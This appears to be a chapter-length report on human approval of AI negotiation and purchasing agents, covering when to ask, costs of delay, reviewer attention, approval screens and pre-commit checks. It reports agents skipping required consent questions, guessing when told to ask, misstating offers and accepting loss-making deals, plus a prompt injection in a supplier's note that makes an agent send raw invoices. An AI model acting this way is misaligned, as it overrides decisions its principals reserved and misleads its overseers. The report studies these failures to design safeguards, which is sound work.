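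Asking fewer questions doesn't necessarily make an agent better. gpt-oss-20B hardly ever asked an unnecessary question, but it also skipped three-quarters of the necessary ones. When Liu told two other models not to bother the user, each model's success rate fell by 4 percentage points. Telling them to ask when unsure raised the rates by 3 and 4 points, too little to rule out chance. A checklist of the scoring criteria raised them by 9 and 5 points.

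In the most common breach, the agent skipped a consent question and submitted a personal detail that the user had asked to be consulted about. This happened in 22% of ordinary episodes. In 97.9% of these breaches, the service needed the detail, so the user would have said yes.

A value-of-information calculation would make an agent more likely to skip an approval that its mandate requires. If an airline requires a date of birth, for example, the traveller will almost certainly agree to share it, so asking seems worthless because the answer is unlikely to change anything. But the traveller reserved that decision, so the agent still has to ask. The calculation is useful for consultations, where the agent wants information, but the agent should not use it to decide whether to seek a required approval. A principal who finds these approvals tiresome can widen the mandate. Otherwise, code can hold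 back the form until the principal consents, though Liu did not test this safeguard.

Agents also guessed when they were explicitly told to ask. In one version of each task, the user's notes said that a preference was undecided and that the agent should ask before booking. The agents asked in only 46% of these episodes. Their overall rate of correct choices barely changed, because guessing helped when the user turned out not to want the feature and hurt when the user did. An average success rate would hide the harm to users who wanted the feature.

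Stronger models have trouble with this too. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, reports that frontier coding agents do well with complete instructions but collapse when something is missing or ambiguous. Its score combines precision P, the share of questions that were useful, with recall R, the share of real obstacles that the agent asked about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

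An agent that faces two obstacles and asks ten questions, two of them useful, scores 2 × 0.2 × 1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.33. After training on a version of this score, a 32-billion-parameter model asked better questions and succeeded more often, including in domains it wasn't trained on.

### Asking during a negotiation

A single score of this kind works less well for bargaining. Failing to ask a necessary question about the 1,000 units could cost the buyer a $4,000 deal, while asking an unnecessary one takes ten minutes. Liu reports success and burden separately, so users can decide how much an interruption is worth.

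Agents in Liu's negotiation test also skipped required approvals, even though asking took only one turn, so making questions quicker to ask is unlikely to be enough to prevent this.

The booking test's labels need some changes to fit negotiation, however. Its prices are fixed, and the agent asks about options that already exist. A negotiating agent sometimes has to ask about a price that nobody has offered. If it proposed $55 without asking, the supplier could accept before the manager had approved the price. In the negotiation test, agents sought approval for prices that nobody had offered in up to 27% of episodes. Some of these requests misstated the supplier's offer, which is never necessary, while others proposed a counter-offer, which can be.

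Negotiation adds a risk that the booking test doesn't include: the supplier may learn the buyer's limit. Asking the manager for a highest price, instead of asking only about $56, may avoid a second interruption, but it gives the agent another limit to keep secret. If the supplier would have settled for $56 but learns that the buyer can pay $57, the buyer pays $1,000 more.

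## How much does waiting for a person cost?

When the buyer's agent asks the purchasing manager about $56, the manager needs ten minutes to answer, but the agent may wait four hours for the reply. In that time, the buyer's factory gets closer to running out of parts and the supplier may sell to somebody else.

### How delay affects the price

Economists often represent the cost of delay with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a deal each time an offer fails. With a factor of 0.9, a deal worth $4,000 now is worth $3,600 if it takes one more offer and $3,240 if it takes two.

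Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, worked out how two rational bargainers would divide a surplus if they took turns making offers, had no deadline and knew each other's discount factors. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Modeling Bargaining*, give the reasoning. Each side offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless. Let b be the buyer's factor and s the supplier's. Suppose the buyer keeps a share x of the surplus when it makes the offer, and y when the supplier does. The buyer could refuse the supplier's offer and get x one step later, so y = b × x. By the same logic, the buyer's offer must leave the supplier 1 − x = s × (1 − y). Together these give:

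x = (1 − s) ÷ (1 − b × s)

If both factors are 0.95, a buyer that makes the first offer keeps 51% of the $10,000 surplus, and the price is about $54.87 a unit. If the buyer's factor is 0.90 because its factory is short of parts, its share falls to 34% and the price rises to $56.55.

In this model the supplier accepts the first offer, so there is no actual delay, but the buyer still pays more. It also makes no difference who would cause the delay, so a buyer that is short of parts gets worse terms even if the slow approvals are on the supplier's side.

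Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs each side a fixed amount, which is closer to how a manager's time is spent. If the side that makes the first offer has the lower cost per round, it gets the whole surplus. If it has the higher cost, it gets only an amount equal to the other side's cost per round. So if every round cost the buyer $80 in the manager's time and the supplier $1, a buyer who made the first offer would keep $1 of the $10,000. Real negotiators are unlikely to reason so strictly, but the result suggests that a side that involves a person in every round is at a disadvantage against one whose rounds cost almost nothing.

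A deadline can make a pause even more expensive. Osborne and Rubinstein show that when the number of offers is fixed and delay has no other cost, whoever makes the last offer gets everything, because the other side would get nothing by refusing. Suppose the supplier asks for $59 at 4 p.m., the deadline is 5 p.m. and the manager replies at 4:59. The buyer has no time to bargain over a counter-offer, so the supplier has in effect made the last offer. In experiments, however, people often reject a final offer they find insulting, and Osborne and Rubinstein note that many of the resulting divisions are near half and half or two-thirds to one-third.

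### How many rounds do AI agents need?

Real negotiations often take longer than Rubinstein's model predicts, partly because each side is unsure what the deal is worth to the other. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu tested language models under this kind of uncertainty. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. For up to ten rounds, they take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be around 80 units or around 40.

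The experiment covered 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In a core set of 2,160, each model bargained with itself. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time but took 2.98 rounds on average, while perfectly rational players would have taken 1.25.

The prompts gave each side a discount factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 per round. The agents captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before discounting and 66.2% after it. Delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus, depending on the discount factors.

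| Models | Average rounds | Surplus before discounting | Surplus after discounting | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

The flagship models found better contracts than the baseline models but took longer to reach them, which cancelled out their advantage. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the surplus before discounting, but only 50.8% after it, because it took an average of 3.75 rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 captured 98.2% before discounting and 76.9% after it, taking an average of 2.68 rounds.

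These losses result from the assumed discount factors. Two language models can exchange offers in seconds, and few deals lose a tenth of their value in that time, so Liang and Xu call the discounted figures a stress test. The figures become more realistic when a person has to approve every offer, because each round can then take hours.

The agents also bargained for longer when their prompt didn't say that a deal lost value with delay. When Liang and Xu removed this discounting from the prompt, the average rose from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds in otherwise similar negotiations, with no significant change in the undiscounted surplus. A manager who has to answer a question in every round should therefore tell the agent that delay reduces the deal's value, or limit the number of rounds. Liang and Xu recommend a cap on rounds and a rule for escalating stalled talks.

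### Replacing a pause with a profit check

If a pause is meant to stop deals that lose money, a program may be able to stop them without any waiting. The agents in this experiment had instructions never to accept a contract at a loss, but the baseline models did so in 19.2% of cases. Two older models without reasoning, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%), accounted for most of these. The flagship models made no such contracts in the core set. When flagship models from different companies bargained with each other, they made three in 1,440 negotiations, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

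In 79% of the 138 loss-making contracts in the core set, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. The agents often used confident strategic language when they made mistakes, which could persuade a manager who read only the explanation. A program that recalculates the profit from the contract terms avoids that risk.

Liang and Xu consider such a check essential for baseline models and recommend lighter monitoring for stronger ones. They deliberately left out human approval, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the losses a person would have caught. A buyer's profit also depends on a sales forecast, and if the forecast is too high, the program will let a bad contract through, so a person is still useful for judging the forecast.

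### Real patience and prompted patience

In Rubinstein's model, one number represents both how much a bargainer loses by waiting and how patiently it behaves. Liang and Xu point out that a principal with an AI agent can separate the two. The real loss from delay depends on things like the factory's stock of parts, but the principal chooses how much patience to write into the agent's prompt.

The choice of discount factors has a large effect on how the surplus is divided. Buyers received 71% of it when their factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, but 40% when the factors were reversed. This gap was smaller than theory predicts (about 91% versus 13%) because the models tended towards more equal divisions.

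Liang and Xu then varied the patience factor in one agent's prompt, kept the other side's at 0.9, and scored the deals using the principal's real factor. When the real factor was 0.9, stating it accurately gave the best average result for all nine models as sellers, but for only four as buyers. GPT-5-mini, for example, earned more as a buyer when its prompt gave a factor of 0.7. When the real factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did better as sellers with a prompt that overstated it.

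A principal whose approvals are slow and costly may therefore gain by telling the agent to bargain as if delay cost little. This conflicts with telling the agent to save rounds, so the better instruction depends on whether the principal loses more from delay or from a worse price. Liang and Xu told each agent the other's discount factor, but a real supplier cannot see the buyer's prompt. They did not test whether an agent's patience has the same effect when the other side doesn't know about it.

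### When the supplier may leave

The cost of waiting can also be a risk of losing the deal altogether. In an invented example, the supplier has a 2% chance of leaving in each hour that it waits, and every approval takes four hours. The chance that the supplier is still there is:

0.98 ^ (hours waited)

With a single approval before the final accept, the supplier waits four hours, and the chance that the deal survives the wait is 0.98⁴, or about 92%. With five pauses, the supplier waits 20 hours, and the chance falls to 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The four extra pauses must therefore raise the buyer's gain from a completed deal by about 38% to make up for the lower chance of completing it.

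Suppose a single approval leads to a deal at $56, worth $4,000 to the buyer. To justify five pauses, the buyer would need a deal worth about $5,530, at a price of about $54.47. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, consulting a user raised payouts by 13.7% on average, measured on a slightly different scale.

| Time per approval | Supplier still there after one pause | After five pauses | Improvement needed to justify five |
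|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99.7% | 98.3% | 1.4% |
| 1 hour | 98.0% | 90.4% | 8.4% |
| 4 hours | 92.2% | 66.8% | 38% |

Getting answers faster can be more valuable than removing pauses. If a manager answers in ten minutes, the agents can consult them in every round without too much delay.

The calculation assumes that the supplier is equally likely to leave in every hour, but a supplier that expects one approval may wait for it and then lose patience at the fifth. The calculation also leaves out deals that only a consultation can save, such as the one at $56 when the agent cannot go above $54 on its own.

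The factors used by Liang and Xu can represent this risk, as the discount in Weitzman's formula can, although their paper mentions this only as an analogy. If the risk is 2% an hour, a four-hour round has a factor of 0.98⁴, or about 0.92, which is close to the mildest value in their experiment.

### Competing with agents that answer at once

A supplier may lose a sale by pausing before it makes its first offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents ordered from agents that represented restaurants and building contractors. The customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time. The gap was smallest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third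 13.3% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses in such a market could gain more by answering faster than by improving what they sell. If a business's agent waited four hours for human approval, its quote would probably arrive after its rivals' quotes, though the study did not test this. It is less certain how strong the effect would be outside the simulation. In a related test of search rankings, the three businesses were identical. If their proposals were also identical, a customer lost nothing by taking the first one, and the result doesn't show how much cheaper a late proposal would have to be to win. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

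A supplier could avoid the problem by approving a standard quote in advance. Its agent could then answer at once and pause for approval later if the customer asks for something unusual. If customers can accept the quote immediately, the supplier must be willing to honour its terms.

The same results give customers a reason to add a pause. An agent that has to wait an hour before accepting can compare all the proposals that arrive in that hour. If every customer's agent waited like this, suppliers would gain less from answering in seconds, and a supplier that needed half an hour for approval could still compete.

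### Many negotiations and one reviewer

The wait for an answer also depends on how many other agents are asking. In another invented example, a company starts 20 negotiations in an eight-hour day, and one reviewer can handle ten requests an hour on average. If requests arrive at random and vary randomly in how long they take, the standard queueing formula gives the average time from request to answer:

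minutes per request = 60 ÷ (10 − requests per hour)

| Pauses per negotiation | Requests per hour | Time for each request | Total wait per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 2 | 5 | 12 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 3 | 7.5 | 24 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 4 | 10 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Tripling the number of pauses multiplies the total wait by nine, because each negotiation has more requests and each request spends longer in the queue. With four pauses, requests arrive as fast as the reviewer can handle them. The reviewer is sometimes idle by chance and cannot make up the lost time later, so the backlog tends to grow.

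An automatic check therefore saves more time than the pause it replaces would have taken. If a profit check replaces one of three human pauses, each remaining request takes 12 minutes instead of 24, even in negotiations that the check would never have stopped.

### What should happen if nobody answers?

An agent also needs to know what to do when the reviewer is too busy to answer in time. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe studied this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011), with software assistants that a research group at the University of Southern California used in 2000. Among other tasks, each assistant decided whether to tell colleagues that its user would be late for a meeting.

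In the first version, an assistant that asked its user a question waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers then set a five-minute limit, after which the assistant acted alone. After one such timeout, an assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered Tambe for an unwanted presentation. In a separate failure, an assistant followed a rule it had learned and postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes each time.

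Scerri and colleagues replaced these fixed rules with "transfer-of-control strategies", which plan in advance who will control the decision and for how long. H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide before the decision passes to the agent. D marks a step that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting. HDA means asking the human, extending the time, and letting the agent decide if there is still no answer.

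The value of a strategy is the expected quality of the decision minus the expected cost of waiting and of any step that buys time. Scerri and colleagues calculated it for several situations:

| Situation | Agent decides at once | Wait indefinitely for the user | Ask, then agent decides | Ask, postpone, then agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
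| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The losses are enormous because the model assumes that they grow exponentially with waiting time. A buyer waiting for its manager usually has less to lose, but the comparison of the other strategies is still useful. Asking the user was well worthwhile for the small meetings, but for the large one, where the user was away and had only a passive role, it was no better than letting the agent decide.

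Scerri and colleagues prove that an agent should eventually take a decision back if the expected loss from further waiting comes to exceed the advantage of the person's judgment over its own. In their model, extending the deadline helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate. Another hour won't produce an answer from a manager on a long flight, and a manager at a desk will probably answer without it. The best number of extensions depends on the situation. The improved assistants could postpone a meeting at most three times, because each delay annoyed the participants more than the last.

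The right time limit also depends on how the agent reaches the person. Users took an average of five minutes to answer a message on their workstation and an hour to answer one on a handheld device. They took about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If response times follow the random pattern that Scerri and colleagues assume, a five-minute limit is long enough for 63% of the workstation answers but only 8% of the handheld ones. With a five-minute limit on both devices, the agent would make nearly all the decisions for a user away from the office. These times come from one research group in 2000, and a company would need to measure its own.

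After the change, the assistants monitored meetings around the clock and never repeated the serious mistakes. They still made small ones, such as handing a decision to the user a few minutes too early.

### Refusing, accepting or asking for more time

Suppose the supplier's $56 offer in the component purchase is about to expire and the manager has not replied. The agent could refuse the offer, accept it, or ask the supplier for four more hours. The best default depends on how much an unwanted order would cost.

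The following figures are invented. The manager would approve the offer with 80% probability, and the deal would then be worth $4,000. Otherwise, the order is a mistake that costs the buyer an amount L. The manager has a 70% chance of replying during the extension, and the supplier still has a 2% chance of leaving each hour. The average results are:

| Default | L = $1,000 | L = $10,000 | L = $40,000 |
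|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse now | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Accept now | $3,000 | $1,200 | −$4,800 |
| Extend, then accept if there is no reply | $2,896 | $2,398 | $738 |
| Extend, then refuse if there is no reply | $2,066 | $2,066 | $2,066 |

Accepting at once is best only when a mistake costs less than about $1,700. Between $1,700 and $16,000, the agent should extend and then accept, and above $16,000 it should extend and then refuse. An order of 1,000 components at $56 each costs $56,000, so buying parts that don't fit and can't be returned would be a mistake costing well over $16,000.

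Refusing at once is never the best choice here because the extension is free. In other cases, a supplier may deny an extension or charge for it, since holding the price gives the buyer an option. Without an extension, the agent should accept if a mistake would cost less than $16,000 and refuse if it would cost more. The agent may be able to avoid that choice if the deadline leaves time to try the manager again or message a deputy.

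The agent also needs permission to accept on a timeout. The $56 price is in the ask-first band, so an agent that treats silence as approval exceeds its mandate unless the manager has agreed to this in advance. The manager might allow it for repeat orders of a component the factory already uses, and require the agent to refuse anything new if no reply comes. Scerri and colleagues similarly let users forbid their assistants to act alone in particular situations, such as the last five minutes before a meeting.

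## Does the person approving catch bad deals?

An approval gate stops a bad deal only if the manager sees the real terms, can tell that they are bad, and is still attentive when the request arrives. Pan and colleagues found that agents sometimes misreport offers to their users, so the terms on the screen should come from the software that records the offers.

### A market without approvals

Anthropic's Project Deal, run in December 2025 and published in April 2026, gives some idea of what people notice about deals agents make for them. Anthropic recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. After interviews of less than ten minutes, the employees' Claude agents traded for them without consulting them or getting their sign-off. Anthropic says agents should not work this way in the real world. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

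Anthropic ran this market alongside three others with the same people and goods. Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everyone in two of the four, including the one that counted. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Based on 782 deals across all four markets, Anthropic estimates that Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was only $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

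Participants then looked at their results from all four markets, without knowing how the markets differed. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that could easily be chance.

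Those 11 people weren't necessarily wrong, because someone might reasonably prefer a better item at a worse price. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence that people didn't notice the difference in prices. They could also compare results from the other markets, which someone approving a single deal could not do.

One participant's agent bought the exact snowboard that the participant already owned. The participant would probably have caught this if asked to approve the purchase. Participants probably would not have caught the worse prices, because $38 for a broken bicycle looks fair to someone who doesn't know that another agent could have got $65. Both conclusions are inferences, because participants rated deals afterwards and were never asked to approve them. They might have looked harder if their answer had decided whether the deal went ahead.

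Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents knew what their people wanted. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for another book. They also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared their rankings with their agents'. The two agreed on 61% of pairs, while guessing would get 50%. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but an agent choosing between two of the books would still pick the wrong one about four times in ten. The market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the participants, and less because of how they traded.

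An approval gate could supply some of that information, since most people can quickly say whether they want to read a particular book. They would find it harder to tell whether the agent could have got a better one. *AI帮你讨价还价？*, a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites the Financial Times, reports that some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their person had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. Someone approving such a swap would see a mediocre book but might not learn that the agent had chosen to concede.

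### Approving almost everything

People often go along with an automated system's suggestion instead of checking it, which researchers call automation bias. A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people receive so many requests that they stop reading them closely. The largest recent test of reviewers' attention involved coding agents, which ask permission before they run commands.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are safe. If 97% of an agent's deals were good, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them.

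Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study of what reviewers miss. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

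The testers caught only six commands that the automated check had allowed. If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the check, the number blocked would have risen from 937 to 943. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own code, and shell commands are harder to understand than prices. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Fatigue alone can't explain the result, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. A company that sends its manager fewer requests should expect some improvement, but it can't assume the manager will then catch most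 bad deals.

Too many prompts can also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the problem was automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Approving a script called "setup.py", for example, seems routine but authorises whatever the script contains. A request such as "Accept the supplier's revised offer?" would have the same fault, because it doesn't state the terms of the offer.

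*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when necessary review its approval requests less closely. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents had done, so many would have had little chance of finding a mistake later. Reading everything is hardly practical, since Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all the output of their Claude agents.

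### Do fewer and clearer requests help?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be easier to judge than single commands because they describe a whole piece of work. They may also contain more to object to. Anthropic's figures don't show whether users rejected the right plans.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of the approval screen. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". An instruction planted in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so a person who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

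The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. The most basic screen showed a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps in time order. The last screen had the same facts as the log, but connected them to state the consequence: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and approving would send it to the auditor.

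| Approval screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it better is uncertain, because after statistical adjustment the estimate ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. The two most detailed screens also took more mental effort than the short description. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people did equally badly with both of these screens, approving 7 of 30 bad requests on each.

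Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of bad requests, more than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught. The tasks were different, but one likely reason is that the volunteers were only reviewing requests, while the testers were also trying to code. Half the requests the volunteers saw were bad, which probably made them more suspicious.

Bad deals should be much rarer in a working purchasing department, which makes wrongly refused deals more important. If 20 of 1,000 deals were bad, then at the rates in the table, a manager with the short description would catch 9 of them and refuse 82 good deals. With the consequence stated, the manager would catch 15 bad deals and refuse 139 good ones, so catching 6 more bad deals would mean refusing 57 more good ones. That may be acceptable if a refusal only means the agent has to answer a question, but not if the supplier leaves.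 A real manager who rarely sees a bad deal would probably refuse fewer deals of both kinds.

A company can sort requests first so that its reviewers see fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a model screened 18 actions by an agent and passed 10 to a person, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. AWS also advises sorting in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, warning that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. But it recommends using fixed rules, because a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent could be tricked into calling a risky request safe. In a negotiation, that text includes everything the supplier writes.

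### What the approval screen should show

Hossain and colleagues built their last screen on four principles. It quotes the user's original instructions, shows the exact action as the software recorded it, states the combined effect of that action and the relevant earlier steps, and links each claim to its evidence. The screen also shows when evidence is missing.

The table applies these principles to the component purchase and adds what a negotiation needs, such as the other offers available.

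| On the screen | Example | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact terms | 1,000 units at $56, delivery in two weeks, two years' exclusivity | A clause the manager never wanted |
| The mandate, in the manager's words | "Ask me above $54. Never go above $60." | An agent that has misunderstood its limits |
| Distance from the limits | $2 above what the agent may accept alone, $4 below the ceiling | How close the deal is to being worthless |
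| Offers so far | Supplier: $63, $59, $57, $56 | A supplier that is still lowering its price |
| Alternatives | Another supplier's quote of $55, delivery in three weeks | A better deal elsewhere |
| The supplier's own words | "We can hold $56 until Friday." | A deadline that the agent misreported or invented |
| Missing facts | Safety certificate not confirmed | A question to ask before approving |

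The distance from the ceiling could mislead the manager if shown alone. A price $4 below the ceiling looks like a saving, but the ceiling is only the most the buyer would pay. The other supplier's quote of $55 is a better guide to whether $56 is a good price. Project Deal suggests that people need such a comparison to notice a poor price, and perhaps a more prominent one than its participants had.

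The supplier's own words are also risky, because the supplier can write them to influence the manager. A message that the factory is about to close for a month may be false even if the agent reports it accurately. The screen should show who wrote the message and keep it separate from facts the software has checked.

Stating the combined effect could help with a problem that a final approval usually misses. In the internet-bill case from Liu's test, the screen could also show, "Your agent told the company your $145 minimum before the company agreed to $145." The principal could then refuse the deal, negotiate in person or change the agent's instructions before the next negotiation.

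Such a statement depends on software finding the connection. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor found 89.2% of 120 violations. If it misses one, the screen shows no problem, and the reviewer may trust it more than a plain log. The agent's recommendation could create the same false confidence. They cite research showing that explanations can make people rely too heavily on AI unless the explanations also make its conclusions easier to check. Their screen therefore describes the consequence but doesn't recommend a decision. A purchasing screen could leave out "I recommend accepting" and let the manager judge the terms.

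### Testing reviewers with planted deals

A company can't tell whether its reviewers catch bad deals from how often they approve or how confident they feel. In an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

Anthropic's experiment suggests a better way to measure this. From time to time, the company could send the manager a fake approval request with a known fault, such as a price of $61 or the wrong connector. The system would discard the manager's answer so that nothing reached the supplier. The detection rate is then:

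d = planted deals refused ÷ planted deals shown

A manager who refuses everything would score 100%, so the company also needs to count how many good deals the manager refuses. The faults should vary, because someone who always notices a wrong connector may never notice a bad price. To test price, the company could plant a deal at $58 and show an otherwise identical quote of $55 on the same screen. Planting deals both early and late in the day would also show whether the manager's attention declines.

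Reliably estimating how often a reviewer catches bad deals takes time. If the reviewer refuses 15 of 20 planted bad deals, the measured rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 51% to 91%. With 75 refusals out of 100, the range narrows to about 65% to 83%. A reviewer who handles 40 requests a day, one in 50 of them planted, would need 25 working days to see 20 planted deals. Planting them more often would give an answer sooner, but it would waste more of the reviewer's time and could make them unusually alert. It would be fair to tell reviewers that tests happen, without saying when.

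The detection rate also changes the earlier comparison between approval and cancellation, which assumed that the manager would catch every bad deal. Approval prevents only a share d of the expected cost of undoing bad deals (b × R), so it is worth the cost of checking, c, only when:

d × b × R > c

In the earlier example, a perfect reviewer saves an average of $80 per component order. A reviewer who catches 75% of bad orders saves $60, which may still pay for half an hour of the manager's time. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, the rate Anthropic measured, saves about $11, which pays for only a few minutes.

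## How is a pause built so that the approved deal is the one concluded?

Suppose the purchasing manager approves the supplier's $56 offer four hours after the agent asks about it. By then, the supplier may have changed the delivery date, the manager's company may have cut the budget, or the agent's server may have restarted. To conclude the deal the manager approved, the software has to save the right information before the pause and check it again afterwards.

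### From the request to the deal

The agent first proposes to accept the offer. Code outside the language model intercepts the proposal because $56 is above the $54 that the agent may accept alone. The code saves the state of the negotiation so that a restart doesn't erase it, then shows the manager the exact terms: 1,000 units at $56, delivery in two weeks, offer open until 5 p.m. on Friday.

If the manager agrees, the software records who approved the deal, when the approval expires, which version of the mandate applied, and a hash of the terms. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing one character almost certainly changes the code. Before the acceptance goes out, the software hashes the terms again, compares the result with the recorded hash, and makes four other checks.

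| Check | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The terms match the approved ones | The supplier changes delivery from two weeks to six, and the agent accepts the new version |
| The offer still stands | The supplier has sold the stock, and the factory plans around parts that won't arrive |
| The limits are unchanged | The company has cut the ceiling to $53, and the agent buys at $56 |
| The approval has not expired | The supplier repeats its offer three weeks later, and the agent buys parts the factory no longer needs |
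| The deal has not already gone through | The agent accepts twice, and the supplier bills the buyer $112,000 for 2,000 units |

The last check is the hardest because, if the connection drops just after the agent accepts, the agent can't tell whether the supplier received the message. Resending it could create a second order, and not resending it could leave the factory without parts. The usual solution is to give the acceptance a unique number and reuse that number when resending, so that the supplier's software can discard the duplicate. This works only if the software looks for duplicates, which A2A (Agent2Agent), an open standard for messages between agents, makes optional. If the buyer's agent can't be sure that it does, it should ask for the order's status before resending.

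A small gap also remains between the last check and the acceptance. If the manager lowers the ceiling during that gap, the deal still closes. The buyer can prevent this by having one system check the mandate and send the acceptance in a single step, during which nobody can change the limits. The buyer can't lock the supplier's offer in the same way, so the acceptance should cite the exact offer, and the supplier's software should reject the acceptance if that offer is no longer open.

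Requiring an exact match can be inconvenient. If the supplier lowers its price to $55 during the wait, the hash no longer matches, and the agent has to ask for approval again, even though the deal is better. The manager could instead approve "$56 or less, with everything else the same". The code would then check that the price is no more than $56 and require an exact match only for the other terms.

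### A limit that changed during the talks

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, gives an invented example of a missing check. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days, during which the buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access-management system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company's practical remedy is then the marketplace's dispute process.

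The agents in Liu's negotiation test sometimes made the same mistake. Testers can easily miss it because a negotiation that finishes in seconds leaves little time for anyone to change the limit.

Reid and colleagues' main remedy is for the agent to ask for confirmation before it commits to the final deal. They also recommend mandatory stops for human review of large purchases, and a clearance period in which the principal can intervene before a transaction takes effect. Finally, both agents could send a structured acknowledgement of the terms before either commits.

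Some of these remedies would have worked better here than others. A buyer who had just cut the limit to $10,000 would probably refuse a request to approve $15,000. A clearance period helps only if somebody looks at the deal before the period ends. The acknowledgements would reveal a disagreement about what "delivery" means, but both agents would have confirmed the same price, and a person or program would still have to compare that price with the current limit.

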